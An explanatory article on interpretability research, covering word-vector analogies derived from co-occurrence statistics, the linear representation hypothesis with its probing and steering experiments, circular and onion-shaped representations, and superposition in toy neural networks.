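Word vectors made by counting words and factorising the right table work almost as well as trained ones, and take about ten minutes to compute on one graphics card. The largest patterns match people's names, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia, but the hundredth largest has no obvious theme.

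The simpler loss and equal weighting differ from word2vec's, but the scores suggest that the differences matter little. Karkada and colleagues also assume tiny initial vectors and a smooth descent on the whole corpus at once, but their predicted learning curves still fitted well when they trained with word2vec's usual initial values and small random batches. One step in their argument for training from random initial vectors has not yet been rigorously proved. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a related result for simplified models of the task on which language models train. In these models, concepts emerge as principal components of statistics of the training data.

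The formula gives the vectors, but it doesn't prove that they form parallelograms. To study the parallelograms, Karkada and colleagues measured the offsets for each relation, such as went − going. They found that the offsets share a component built from a few of the large patterns, several of them connected with history or change over time, but also contain a lot of noise. The arithmetic was more accurate for relations whose shared component stood out more clearly.

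As the number of dimensions grows, the shared component strengthens at first, and then noise begins to overwhelm it. Analogy accuracy can stay high even as the parallelogram becomes less exact, because words are farther apart in a larger space and the right answer has fewer close competitors.

### Words as lists of attributes

Why do the offsets for a relation share a component at all? Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, trace it to the way meaning affects word choice. They set out to explain four observations:

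- The top eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table already separate aspects of meaning.
- Analogies become more accurate as more eigenvectors are kept, and then level off.
- Accuracy is higher with PMI than with the plain ratio M(i,j) = P(i,j)/P(i)P(j), of which PMI is the logarithm.
- Analogies survive when the pairs that illustrate them, such as king with queen and man with woman, are removed from the text, as Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos found in 2020.

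The deletion result is awkward for the csPMI account. If king and queen never occur together, their csPMI is minus infinity and the theorem no longer applies, but the analogy still works.

In Korchinski and colleagues' model, a word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal, female or noun. The idea comes from psychology experiments that describe words by lists of features. The researchers assume that every combination of attributes exists as a word and that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. The ratio M(i,j) is then a product with one factor per attribute. In the simplest case, where yes and no are equally common, the factor is 1 + s if the two words agree on the attribute and 1 − s if they differ. Here s, between 0 and 1, is the attribute's strength.

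With two attributes there are four words: man, woman, king and queen. Suppose that royalty has strength 0.6 and gender 0.2. King and queen agree on royalty and differ on gender, so M is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28, and their PMI is log 1.28 = 0.247. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, each PMI value adds a part for royalty to a part for gender:

| | near man | near woman | near king | near queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
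| **man** | 0.652 | 0.247 | −0.734 | −1.139 |
| **woman** | 0.247 | 0.652 | −1.139 | −0.734 |
| **king** | −0.734 | −1.139 | 0.652 | 0.247 |
| **queen** | −1.139 | −0.734 | 0.247 | 0.652 |

Subtracting the row for man from the row for king gives (−1.386, −1.386, 1.386, 1.386). Subtracting woman from queen gives the same result because the gender parts cancel in both cases, so the rows form an exact parallelogram.

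The compressed vectors do too. One eigenvector of this table separates royal from common words and another separates female from male. A third gives all four words the same value, so it cancels out of every offset and we can leave it out. With royalty as the first coordinate and gender as the second, the formula for the vectors gives

- man = (−0.83, −0.45)
- woman = (−0.83, 0.45)
- king = (0.83, −0.45)
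- queen = (0.83, 0.45)

and king − man + woman = (0.83, 0.45), which is queen.

If we keep only the royalty coordinate, which has the larger eigenvalue, king and queen become the same point, so we can't distinguish them by arithmetic. Adding the gender coordinate separates them. This is why accuracy rises with the number of dimensions, and it suggests that relations based on strong attributes should appear first.

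The example also shows why the logarithm helps. Without it, king − man is (−1.44, −0.96, 1.44, 0.96) and queen − woman is (−0.96, −1.44, 0.96, 1.44). The offsets differ because the royalty factor multiplies the gender factor. The table M has an extra eigenvector for the product of the two attributes, with the value 1 for man and queen and −1 for woman and king. On that coordinate, king − man + woman is −3, while queen is 1. An embedding built from M can form nearly perfect parallelograms if it has few dimensions and the attributes are all weak and about equally strong, but it loses them as these product terms enter the embedding. Korchinski and colleagues also found that PMI did better than M on Wikipedia text.

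The PMI result is general. For any number of attributes, and whatever their strengths, the PMI of two words is a constant, plus a part that depends on each word's attributes separately, plus a sum of the form

$$\gamma_1\,\alpha_1\beta_1 + \gamma_2\,\alpha_2\beta_2 + \dots + \gamma_d\,\alpha_d\beta_d$$

where α and β list the two words' attributes as +1 or −1, and each γ depends on how strong and how common the attribute is. The model's vectors are therefore linear functions of the attributes, apart from a constant, so two pairs of words that differ in the same attributes have exactly the same offset.

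### Deleting the pairs

The same algebra explains the deletion result. Korchinski and colleagues represent deletion by setting the PMI of the affected pairs to zero, as if those words co-occurred only by chance. With eight attributes there are 256 words, and each has one partner that differs from it only in gender. Deleting all these pairs changes 256 of the 65,536 entries in the PMI table. That can shift an eigenvalue by roughly 16, while the eigenvalues that correspond to the attributes are on the order of 256, and the gap widens as attributes are added.

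The gender of "king" therefore shows in how often the word occurs with every other gendered word, not only "queen". Korchinski and colleagues made the same deletion in Wikipedia's PMI table, one relation at a time, and accuracy fell only slightly.

Random errors have a similarly small effect, until the embedding has so many dimensions that it starts to include eigenvectors of pure noise. The vocabulary can also be far from complete. In a model with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15 per cent of the 4,096 possible words, added noise, and still got excellent accuracy with 12 or more dimensions. These tests assume that errors and missing words are random, but in real language they are probably less so.

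### What remains idealised

The model assumes that words have independent yes-or-no attributes, which isn't always true of English. Korchinski and colleagues show that the model still works, with small corrections, if some words are neutral on an attribute. But words with several meanings, such as *bank*, don't fit, and some attributes depend on others. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) covers cases where the statistics have a different kind of symmetry and the vectors can lie on circles or curves.

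A more serious problem is that the model predicts too much regularity. With PMI and enough dimensions, it predicts that every relation is a constant offset. Fournier and colleagues found clearly aligned offsets for plurals and verb forms, but only slight alignment for capitals and synonyms. If nationality and being a capital were independent attributes, the offset from France to Paris would match the one from Japan to Tokyo much better than the one from France to Beijing, but in real vectors the difference is small.

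Noise could explain part of this, since it hides weak attributes more easily than strong ones. To test that, researchers would have to measure how strong and independent each attribute is in real text, without using analogy scores, and then predict which relations have a constant offset. Such a prediction would be stronger evidence than the four observations the model reproduces, which were all known before Korchinski and colleagues built it.

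## Do language models represent concepts as straight directions?

The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea behind word offsets to the activations of language models. It is usually stated as the claim that a network represents features as directions in activation space. The phrase caught on after *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing whether the hypothesis is true.

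### Reading, steering and adding up

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for at least three claims. The first is that a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, can detect a concept, such as whether the text is in French. The second is that adding a fixed vector to the activation switches the output to French and changes nothing else about it. The third is that the whole activation is a sum of feature directions.

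A linear probe can read information from a network's activations that the network does not use in that form. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) trained linear probes on the activations of a network that calculates a² − b², then altered the activations until the probes reported a different value. The alterations changed the probes' output every time, but the network's answer changed to match in only about 1 per cent of cases.

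A linear probe can also miss a concept that the model represents linearly if the probe is trained on the wrong labels. Lee and colleagues describe a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, which looks like evidence against a linear code. But when Neel Nanda and colleagues trained the probes to tell "my" discs from "your" discs, where "my" refers to the player whose turn it is, accuracy reached 99 per cent in the fourth layer. The same direction therefore stands for black on one move and white on the next. A researcher who labelled it "black" would conclude that its meaning changes with context, although its meaning is constant when it is labelled "mine".

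### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the best-known reading experiment with continuous quantities in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave Meta's Llama-2 models news headlines and the names of places, people and works, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each, and fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. They also fitted a small neural network with 256 units to the same activations. If the model stored location in some curved form, the small network should have done much better. The results below are for the largest model, with 70 billion weights. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, on inputs the probe had not seen.

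| Dataset | Names | R², linear probe | R², small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The probe could score well even if the model had no map. If the model had a separate direction for each country, the probe could learn from its training labels to add 46 degrees of latitude for France and 36 for Japan. It would then place every town near the middle of its country, but the geography would be in the probe rather than the model. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the training data and tested the probe on it. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted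 locations are closer to a place's true location than its own prediction is, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others, but in the wrong position. For the dates of historical figures, leaving out a whole century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

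Gurnee and Tegmark caution that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. They looked for single neurons whose weights resemble the probe's direction and, in the smallest Llama-2 model, found one whose activity tracks release dates. When they fixed that neuron's activity at different values, the model changed its guesses about the decade in which a famous song, a film and a book came out. This is evidence that the model uses the information, but it comes from only one neuron and three prompts.

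### Which angles mean anything?

At a model's last layer, the relation between reading and steering follows from a short calculation. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the way a model picks its next token. It turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and it keeps a vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. The probability of y is proportional to e to the power λ(x)·γ(y), so

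$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

If queen − king, woman − man and all similar offsets point the same way, their shared direction is a probe for gender. Its dot product with λ(x) is proportional to the log odds of the female word over the male one, with a positive constant that depends on the pair.

To steer gender without changing other concepts, we add a vector v to λ(x). This shifts the log odds of "queen" over "king" by v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). So v must have a positive dot product with the gender offset, and a dot product of zero with the offset of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as French versus English. The gender offset itself may not meet the second condition, so steering can require a different vector.

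Training doesn't fix the angle between the gender and language offsets. Suppose the gender offset is (1, 0), the language offset is (0, 1) and λ is (2, 3), so the dot products with λ are 2 and 3. If we shear the token vectors so that the language offset becomes (1, 1) while gender stays at (1, 0), and change λ to (2, 1), the dot products are still 2 and 3. The predictions and the loss are unchanged, but the angle between the concepts has gone from 90 degrees to 45. A change in λ can compensate in this way for any invertible matrix applied to the token vectors. The ordinary dot product or cosine between two concept directions may therefore carry no information about meaning.

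Claims that offsets are parallel are more reliable, since parallel vectors stay parallel under any such matrix. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, if a linear property holds in one model, it holds in every model with the same output probabilities. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent.

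Park and colleagues choose a measure that puts freely varying concepts at right angles. They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French reveals almost nothing about its gender. They then replace the dot product of two offsets u and v with the *causal inner product*

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v$$

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. The assumption allows a whole family of such measures, and Park and colleagues take the simplest. With it, multiplying the gender offset by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives the steering vector for gender.

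They tested this on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2, 22 of them from BATS, an analogy test set. For 26 concepts, the offset of each word pair lined up with the average offset of the other pairs far better than the offsets of random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Random pairs are a lenient comparison. A stricter one would shuffle the answers within each relation, as Fournier and colleagues did for word vectors.

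The steering result is more persuasive. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding a small multiple of the gender vector made it "Queen", a larger multiple made it "queen", and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. The odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed, so the vector changed gender without changing capitalisation.

Park and colleagues also report that unrelated concepts are nearly at right angles under their measure. A LessWrong post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objects that this happens "practically everywhere, even at places" where it shouldn't. Two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.016, which is already close to a right angle. Lee and colleagues add that rescaling by the covariance can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular. The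 right angles are therefore weak support for the theory.

The method also needs concepts with two opposite values and pairs of single tokens that express them, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out. Some concepts, such as "is about an animal", have no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the definitions to these concepts.

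### Why training might favour parallel offsets

Park and colleagues define linear representation but don't explain why training would produce it. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a simple model of text. In this model, each token stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the person is royal but not their gender.

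Suppose that in contexts that leave gender open, the model has learned odds of female to male that don't depend on the other concepts. By the equation above, each of these context vectors then has the same dot product with queen − king as with woman − man. The difference between the two offsets is therefore at right angles to all these vectors, so the offsets are identical within the space the vectors span. The assumption is close to the ratio condition for word vectors, and Jiang and colleagues concede that it is too strict for real language.

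Their main argument therefore concerns contexts that do determine gender. After such a context, the word of the wrong gender should have zero probability. Because the probability is an exponential, it only approaches zero as the dot product grows without limit. On problems like this, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, is known to keep lengthening the offset while its direction settles on the one that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. The same contexts shape queen − king and woman − man, so both offsets settle on the same direction.

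The proof covers a simplified part of the training objective, in which the model learns only from contexts that determine a single concept. In simulations of the fuller model with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between token offsets for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1.00. LLaMA-2 showed the predicted alignment between context offsets and word offsets, but it was clearly weaker. Jiang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may not fit in one dimension.

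Like Park and colleagues' argument, this one applies only to the last layer, where the softmax formula holds, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of traits such as refusal and sycophancy in a 28-layer model, where probing and steering worked best at layer 15. They list this mismatch between theory and evidence as an open problem.

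### Days on a circle

A cyclic concept can't have a constant nonzero offset between consecutive items. If "one day later" were a fixed vector v, adding it seven times would lead from Monday back to Monday, so 7v would be zero, and so would v.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models represent the days of the week and the months as points around a circle. They took SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped dictionary directions that point in similar ways, and examined the part of the activations each group reconstructs. They call a feature of two or more dimensions irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude can be split because they vary roughly independently, and breeds of dog can be split because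 a dog has only one breed. A circle can't be split, because a point's horizontal position restricts its vertical one. Real data never fit these definitions perfectly, so they score how close each group comes. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

A linear probe can still identify the day of the week when a model represents the days as points on a circle. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, Monday's projection onto its own direction is 1, Sunday's and Tuesday's are 0.62, and the rest are negative, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. Each day can be read this way, although a single direction can't represent the whole concept.

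To find out whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the circles but got only 8 and 10, so it apparently can't use them for this sum. The researchers then edited the activation at the word for the day:

1. They fitted a map from the activation's five main components to a point on a circle, one point per day.
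2. They replaced the point for Monday, say, with the point for Thursday.
3. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts.

In early layers, this edit moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. For points at other distances from the centre, Mistral's answer followed the point's angle. This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the edit removed almost everything except the circle.

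The circle also doesn't seem to be an artefact of the fitting. Engels and colleagues repeated the edits in the plane that the SAE had found in layer 8 of Mistral, and the edits worked almost as well. Edits in that plane also worked in layer 6, where edits using a circle fitted directly to layer 8's activations had no effect.

What lies between the days is less clear. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" falls slightly towards Sunday and "very late" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle were continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the ring. One of its experiments uses 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", covering every pair of days at five degrees of confidence. Pairs of days that are further apart help test the two accounts. If activations move along the ring, doubt between Monday and Wednesday should produce something like Tuesday,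 which the prompt never mentions. If the model mixes the two days, the activations should cut across the inside of the ring.

Some concepts other than days and months also have curved representations. Lee and colleagues list two studies from 2025 that found spirals, one for the numbers in two-digit addition and one for the periodic table. But Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them. Explaining why the months form a circle requires looking at the statistics of text.

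### Sequences stored by size

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found an encoding that departs further from the hypothesis. They trained gated recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols from a set of 30. These networks are an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps everything in a single state vector.

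Larger networks gave each position its own set of directions. The smallest ones reused the same 30 directions for all positions and marked the position by size. A simplified version of the state after reading c, a, b would be

$$h = 1\cdot e_c + 0.1\cdot e_a + 0.01\cdot e_b$$

where e_c is the direction for symbol c. The largest term wins, so the network outputs c. That output becomes its next input, which lets it subtract the c term, and then a is the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to get at the next.

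They tested three accounts of the state by editing a symbol and checking whether the network repeated the edited sequence. The figures are the share of successful edits:

| Size of state vector | Separate directions for each position | Separate directions for each neighbouring pair | Size code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
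| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

For the network of size 64, neither a linear probe nor a small non-linear network could read the whole sequence from the state at once. Only probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded. But to change a symbol, the researchers simply added the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, scaled for the position. Steering by addition therefore works here even though linear reading fails, which is the reverse of the a² − b² case.

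The last column needs some caution because the size-code edit also worked on the largest networks, which do have separate directions for each position. Its success therefore doesn't show that a network relies on size alone. The evidence that the small networks rely on size alone is that the other edits and the probes failed on them. The setting is also narrow, since an onion code suits reciting a list in order but gives no direct access to, say, the fifth item. Csordás and colleagues think transformers could learn such codes but haven't tested this.

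### What would count as a failure?

In a 2024 essay, Lewis Smith distinguished a strong hypothesis, that all features are linear, from a weak one, that some are. The onion code refutes the strong version as a claim about all neural networks. Nothing could refute the weak version in practice, because its defenders can reply to any counterexample that the feature is not one of the linear ones.

Whether the circles refute the strong version for language models, as they seem to, depends on how the hypothesis is defined. Chris Olah of Anthropic argued in 2024 that the important part is that features are directions that add, and that features need not be one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this sense, since each lies in a flat plane. But if features can have any number of dimensions, the hypothesis is empty, because the whole activation space is itself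 flat and contains every possible feature.

Engels and colleagues avoid this by requiring each feature to be irreducible and to occupy only a few dimensions, nearly at right angles to those of other features. Each activation is then a sum of a few features, drawn from a set with many more features than the space has dimensions. This version still rules out the onion code, in which no set of directions belongs to the second position. It also rules out any feature whose contribution changes direction depending on which other features are present.

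Lee and colleagues propose that every claim should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. A feature y is then linearly represented if some matrix W and offset b predict it from the activation h(x) with an average error no larger than a stated tolerance ε:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,\ell\,(W h(x) + b,\ y(x))\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

A linear probe can fail to read a concept from a model's activations, but with too few examples it will almost always succeed. Seven random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent, so a linear probe can fit any labels to them, including the days of the week. A probe's success is evidence of a linear representation only if there are far more examples than dimensions, or if the probe also works on examples it was not trained on. Whether the model uses the concept is a separate claim, and testing it requires an intervention.

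The definition also turns one general hypothesis into thousands of small ones, each about a single feature in a single model. To recover a general law, researchers would need a rule for predicting which of these are true. Lee and colleagues point to one candidate, from a 2025 study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B by Merullo and colleagues. In that study, a linear map could turn the activation for a country into the activation for its capital, but this failed for companies and their chief executives. The difference tracked how often the two names appeared together in the training text. This is only a correlation so far, but researchers can use it to make predictions about new models and test them.

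## When do networks store more features than they have dimensions?

If features are directions, a layer with 4,096 numbers can hold at most 4,096 of them without interference. Language models appear to track far more properties than that. Their neurons, the individual numbers in a layer that applies a ReLU or a similar function, are also often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, would explain both observations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) asked whether training ever produces superposition, using networks small enough to inspect completely.

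### A network that has to compress

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues invented some. Their input x is a list of n numbers, each of which is a feature by definition. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild them:

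$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i, so h is a sum of directions weighted by strengths, as in the linear representation hypothesis. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with the feature's direction and adds an offset b, called the bias, before applying the ReLU. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

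where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. It stands in for how much a feature would help a real network with its task.

In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network stored the five most important features in one dimension each and did not store the rest, however rare the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it stored extra ones in pairs, with the two features pointing in opposite directions, starting with the less important features. Eventually all the features were in superposition. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI have replicated the basic results.

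### Why rare features can share a dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). The network stores them as h = f₁ − f₂ and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When only one feature is on, its reading is 1 and the other's is 0. The code fails only when both are on, because they cancel and the network reads both as off. That happens with probability p² and gives a squared error of 2, so the expected squared error is 2p².

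The alternative is to give the dimension to the first feature and always read the second as off, which has an expected error of p. If each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half, or below one third if the network outputs the missing feature's average value instead of zero.

The ReLU is essential because, in the same example, a linear readout never recovers more than half the variance of either feature, no matter how rare the features are. Poor performance by a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

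For larger networks, Elhage and colleagues split the loss into a benefit from representing features and a cost of interference. Without a ReLU, it behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises with every overlap. In a linear network, the extra overlap always costs at least as much as an extra feature gains. With the ReLU, the cost depends on how many features are active at once. If features are rare, most inputs contain one or none. When feature i alone is active at strength 1, the second sum becomes

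$$\sum_{j\neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

so a negative overlap costs nothing. A slightly negative bias makes small positive overlaps free as well.

### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension to separate the effects of rarity and importance. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the share of inputs in which each feature is active from 100 to 1 per cent. Each network ended with one of three arrangements, and the phase diagram shows which one occurs at each combination of importance and rarity.

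The on-off example gives a simplified version. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, the expected losses are:

| Arrangement | W | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the second feature | (1, 0) | Ip |
| Ignore the first feature | (0, 1) | p |
| Store both in opposite directions | (1, −1) | (1 + I)p² |

Sharing has the lowest loss if p is below I/(1 + I) when the second feature is the less important one, and below 1/(1 + I) when it is the more important. With equal importance the threshold is one half. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, the threshold falls to about 0.09, because above that, errors on the important feature outweigh the gain from keeping the other. So superposition has the lowest loss only when features are rare enough, and it does so over the widest range of p when they are equally important.

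### The pentagon

Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5 per cent of the time, form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.309 if the vectors have length 1. The others are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of −0.809. Suppose feature 1 is active at strength 1 and the bias is zero. Before and after the ReLU, the five readings are

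$$(1,\ 0.309,\ -0.809,\ -0.809,\ 0.309) \;\rightarrow\; (1,\ 0.309,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.309)$$

The ReLU has removed the two largest errors, and a bias can remove the other two. With vectors 1.20 long and a bias of −0.447, the readings are exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). But the same bias distorts weaker signals, so a feature at strength 0.5 reads as 0.28. The trained networks end up with a slight negative bias and slightly longer vectors.

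The readings are wrong when two features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both at strength 1 and the bias is zero, the readings are (0.191, 0.618, 0.191, 0, 0), so the largest is for feature 2, which is inactive. But if each feature is active in 5 per cent of inputs, two or more of the five are active together in only 2.3 per cent.

We can also calculate what fraction of a dimension each feature has. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

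$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. For the pentagon this is 1 divided by 1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)², which is 1/2.5, or 2/5. The five shares add up to the two available dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), the Redwood Research follow-up, calls the same quantity capacity, and treats superposition as the division of a limited budget among features.

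With 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, the dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions: 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/5 for pentagons, and 3/8 for an eight-cornered solid called a square antiprism. Five features in three dimensions tended to split into a triangle and a pair at right angles to it, so the two groups did not interfere with each other.

### How much overlap is unavoidable?

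A lower limit on interference follows from a short argument about n unit vectors in m dimensions. The table of all their dot products has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least n²/m. The squares of the eigenvalues have the same sum as the squares of the table's entries. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves a total squared overlap of at least n(n − m)/m. For five vectors in a plane that is 7.5, which the pentagon matches exactly. Averaging over all pairs gives the Welch bound on the largest overlap:

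$$\max_{i\neq j} |W_i\cdot W_j| \ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

For 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.015. Random directions typically overlap by 0.016, which is close to the bound, but the worst of the 1.25 billion pairs would overlap by roughly 0.1.

Any two features can therefore interfere very little with each other, but small errors add up when many features are active. One of the sparsity targets He and colleagues set for their SAEs was 80 active features. If 80 features are active at strength 1 in random directions, together they typically shift the reading of another feature by about 0.14.

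The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, m. But recovering n features from m numbers when k of the features are active requires m to be at least of order k log(n/k). This result comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. If each feature is active in a fixed share of inputs, k grows with n, and Elhage and colleagues conclude that the number of features can grow only in proportion to m. The ratio of features to dimensions is higher when features are rarer.

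The width a network needs also depends on how its features are read. According to Shi and colleagues, the width must be close to k² for a single linear map to recover every combination of k active features. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activation needs a width proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. A real network has to read its features with the next layer's weights and ReLUs, so the smaller width may not be enough.

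### How literal is the physics vocabulary?

"Phase change" here means an abrupt change in the best arrangement. In their revised web version, Elhage and colleagues note that they don't use the term in its stricter sense, a discontinuity that arises as a system becomes infinitely large. The three losses in the table above cross as p or I changes. At each crossing, the best W jumps from one arrangement to another and the lowest loss changes slope, which physicists call a first-order transition. The pentagon also stops being the best arrangement if one feature becomes about 2.5 times rarer than the others. Two opposite pairs then have a lower loss, and the fifth feature drops out.

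The boundaries in the phase diagram are sharp partly because only three arrangements were compared. Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the network with two features, one dimension and no bias, and found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly with sparsity. He also found a fourth arrangement, in which two common and important features point the same way and the network can't distinguish them. The team at Redwood Research found that the phase diagram looks quite different when other activation functions replace the ReLU. The general trade-off is therefore much better established than the exact boundaries.

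"Energy levels" is a looser analogy, because no quantum rule restricts which fractions a feature's dimensionality can take. During training, this dimensionality jumps from one fraction to another, and the loss drops suddenly at the same time. McGrath suggests that the weights are moving between separate minima of the loss. The blog post *growth and form in a toy model of superposition* compares training in the same toy model to biological development, with distinct stages.

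The columns of the weight matrix W are points in space, and these points are the corners of the polytopes. If the features are equally important, the vectors have unit length and there is no bias, arranging the points becomes a variant of the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere settle when they repel one another. The repulsion here follows a different formula. This derivation assumes identical, independent features, but real features differ in frequency and importance and often occur together. Elhage and colleagues say that the geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and is probably at least partly peculiar to their model.

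### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A layer can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough dimensions for all its features. For example, if two features are stored on two neurons, one each, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere and there is no superposition.

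Lecomte and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that chance can also produce mixed neurons, even when there are enough neurons for all the features. With random starting weights, one neuron responds slightly more strongly than the others to a given feature. Training increases this lead, helped by noise or by regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler solutions). If the same neuron leads for two features, it can end up representing both. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity and present it as an addition to the superposition account.

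Suppose 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random. There are 4,950 pairs of features, so about five pairs will share a neuron, even though there are ten times as many neurons as features. The layer would need about 5,000 neurons to bring the expected number of collisions below one. The blog post *Incidental polysemanticity* reports that a constant fraction of such collisions survived training in a toy model similar to that of Elhage and colleagues. It is unclear how often they would survive in real networks. If two features never appear in the same input, sharing a neuron does little harm, but training may separate features that do appear together.

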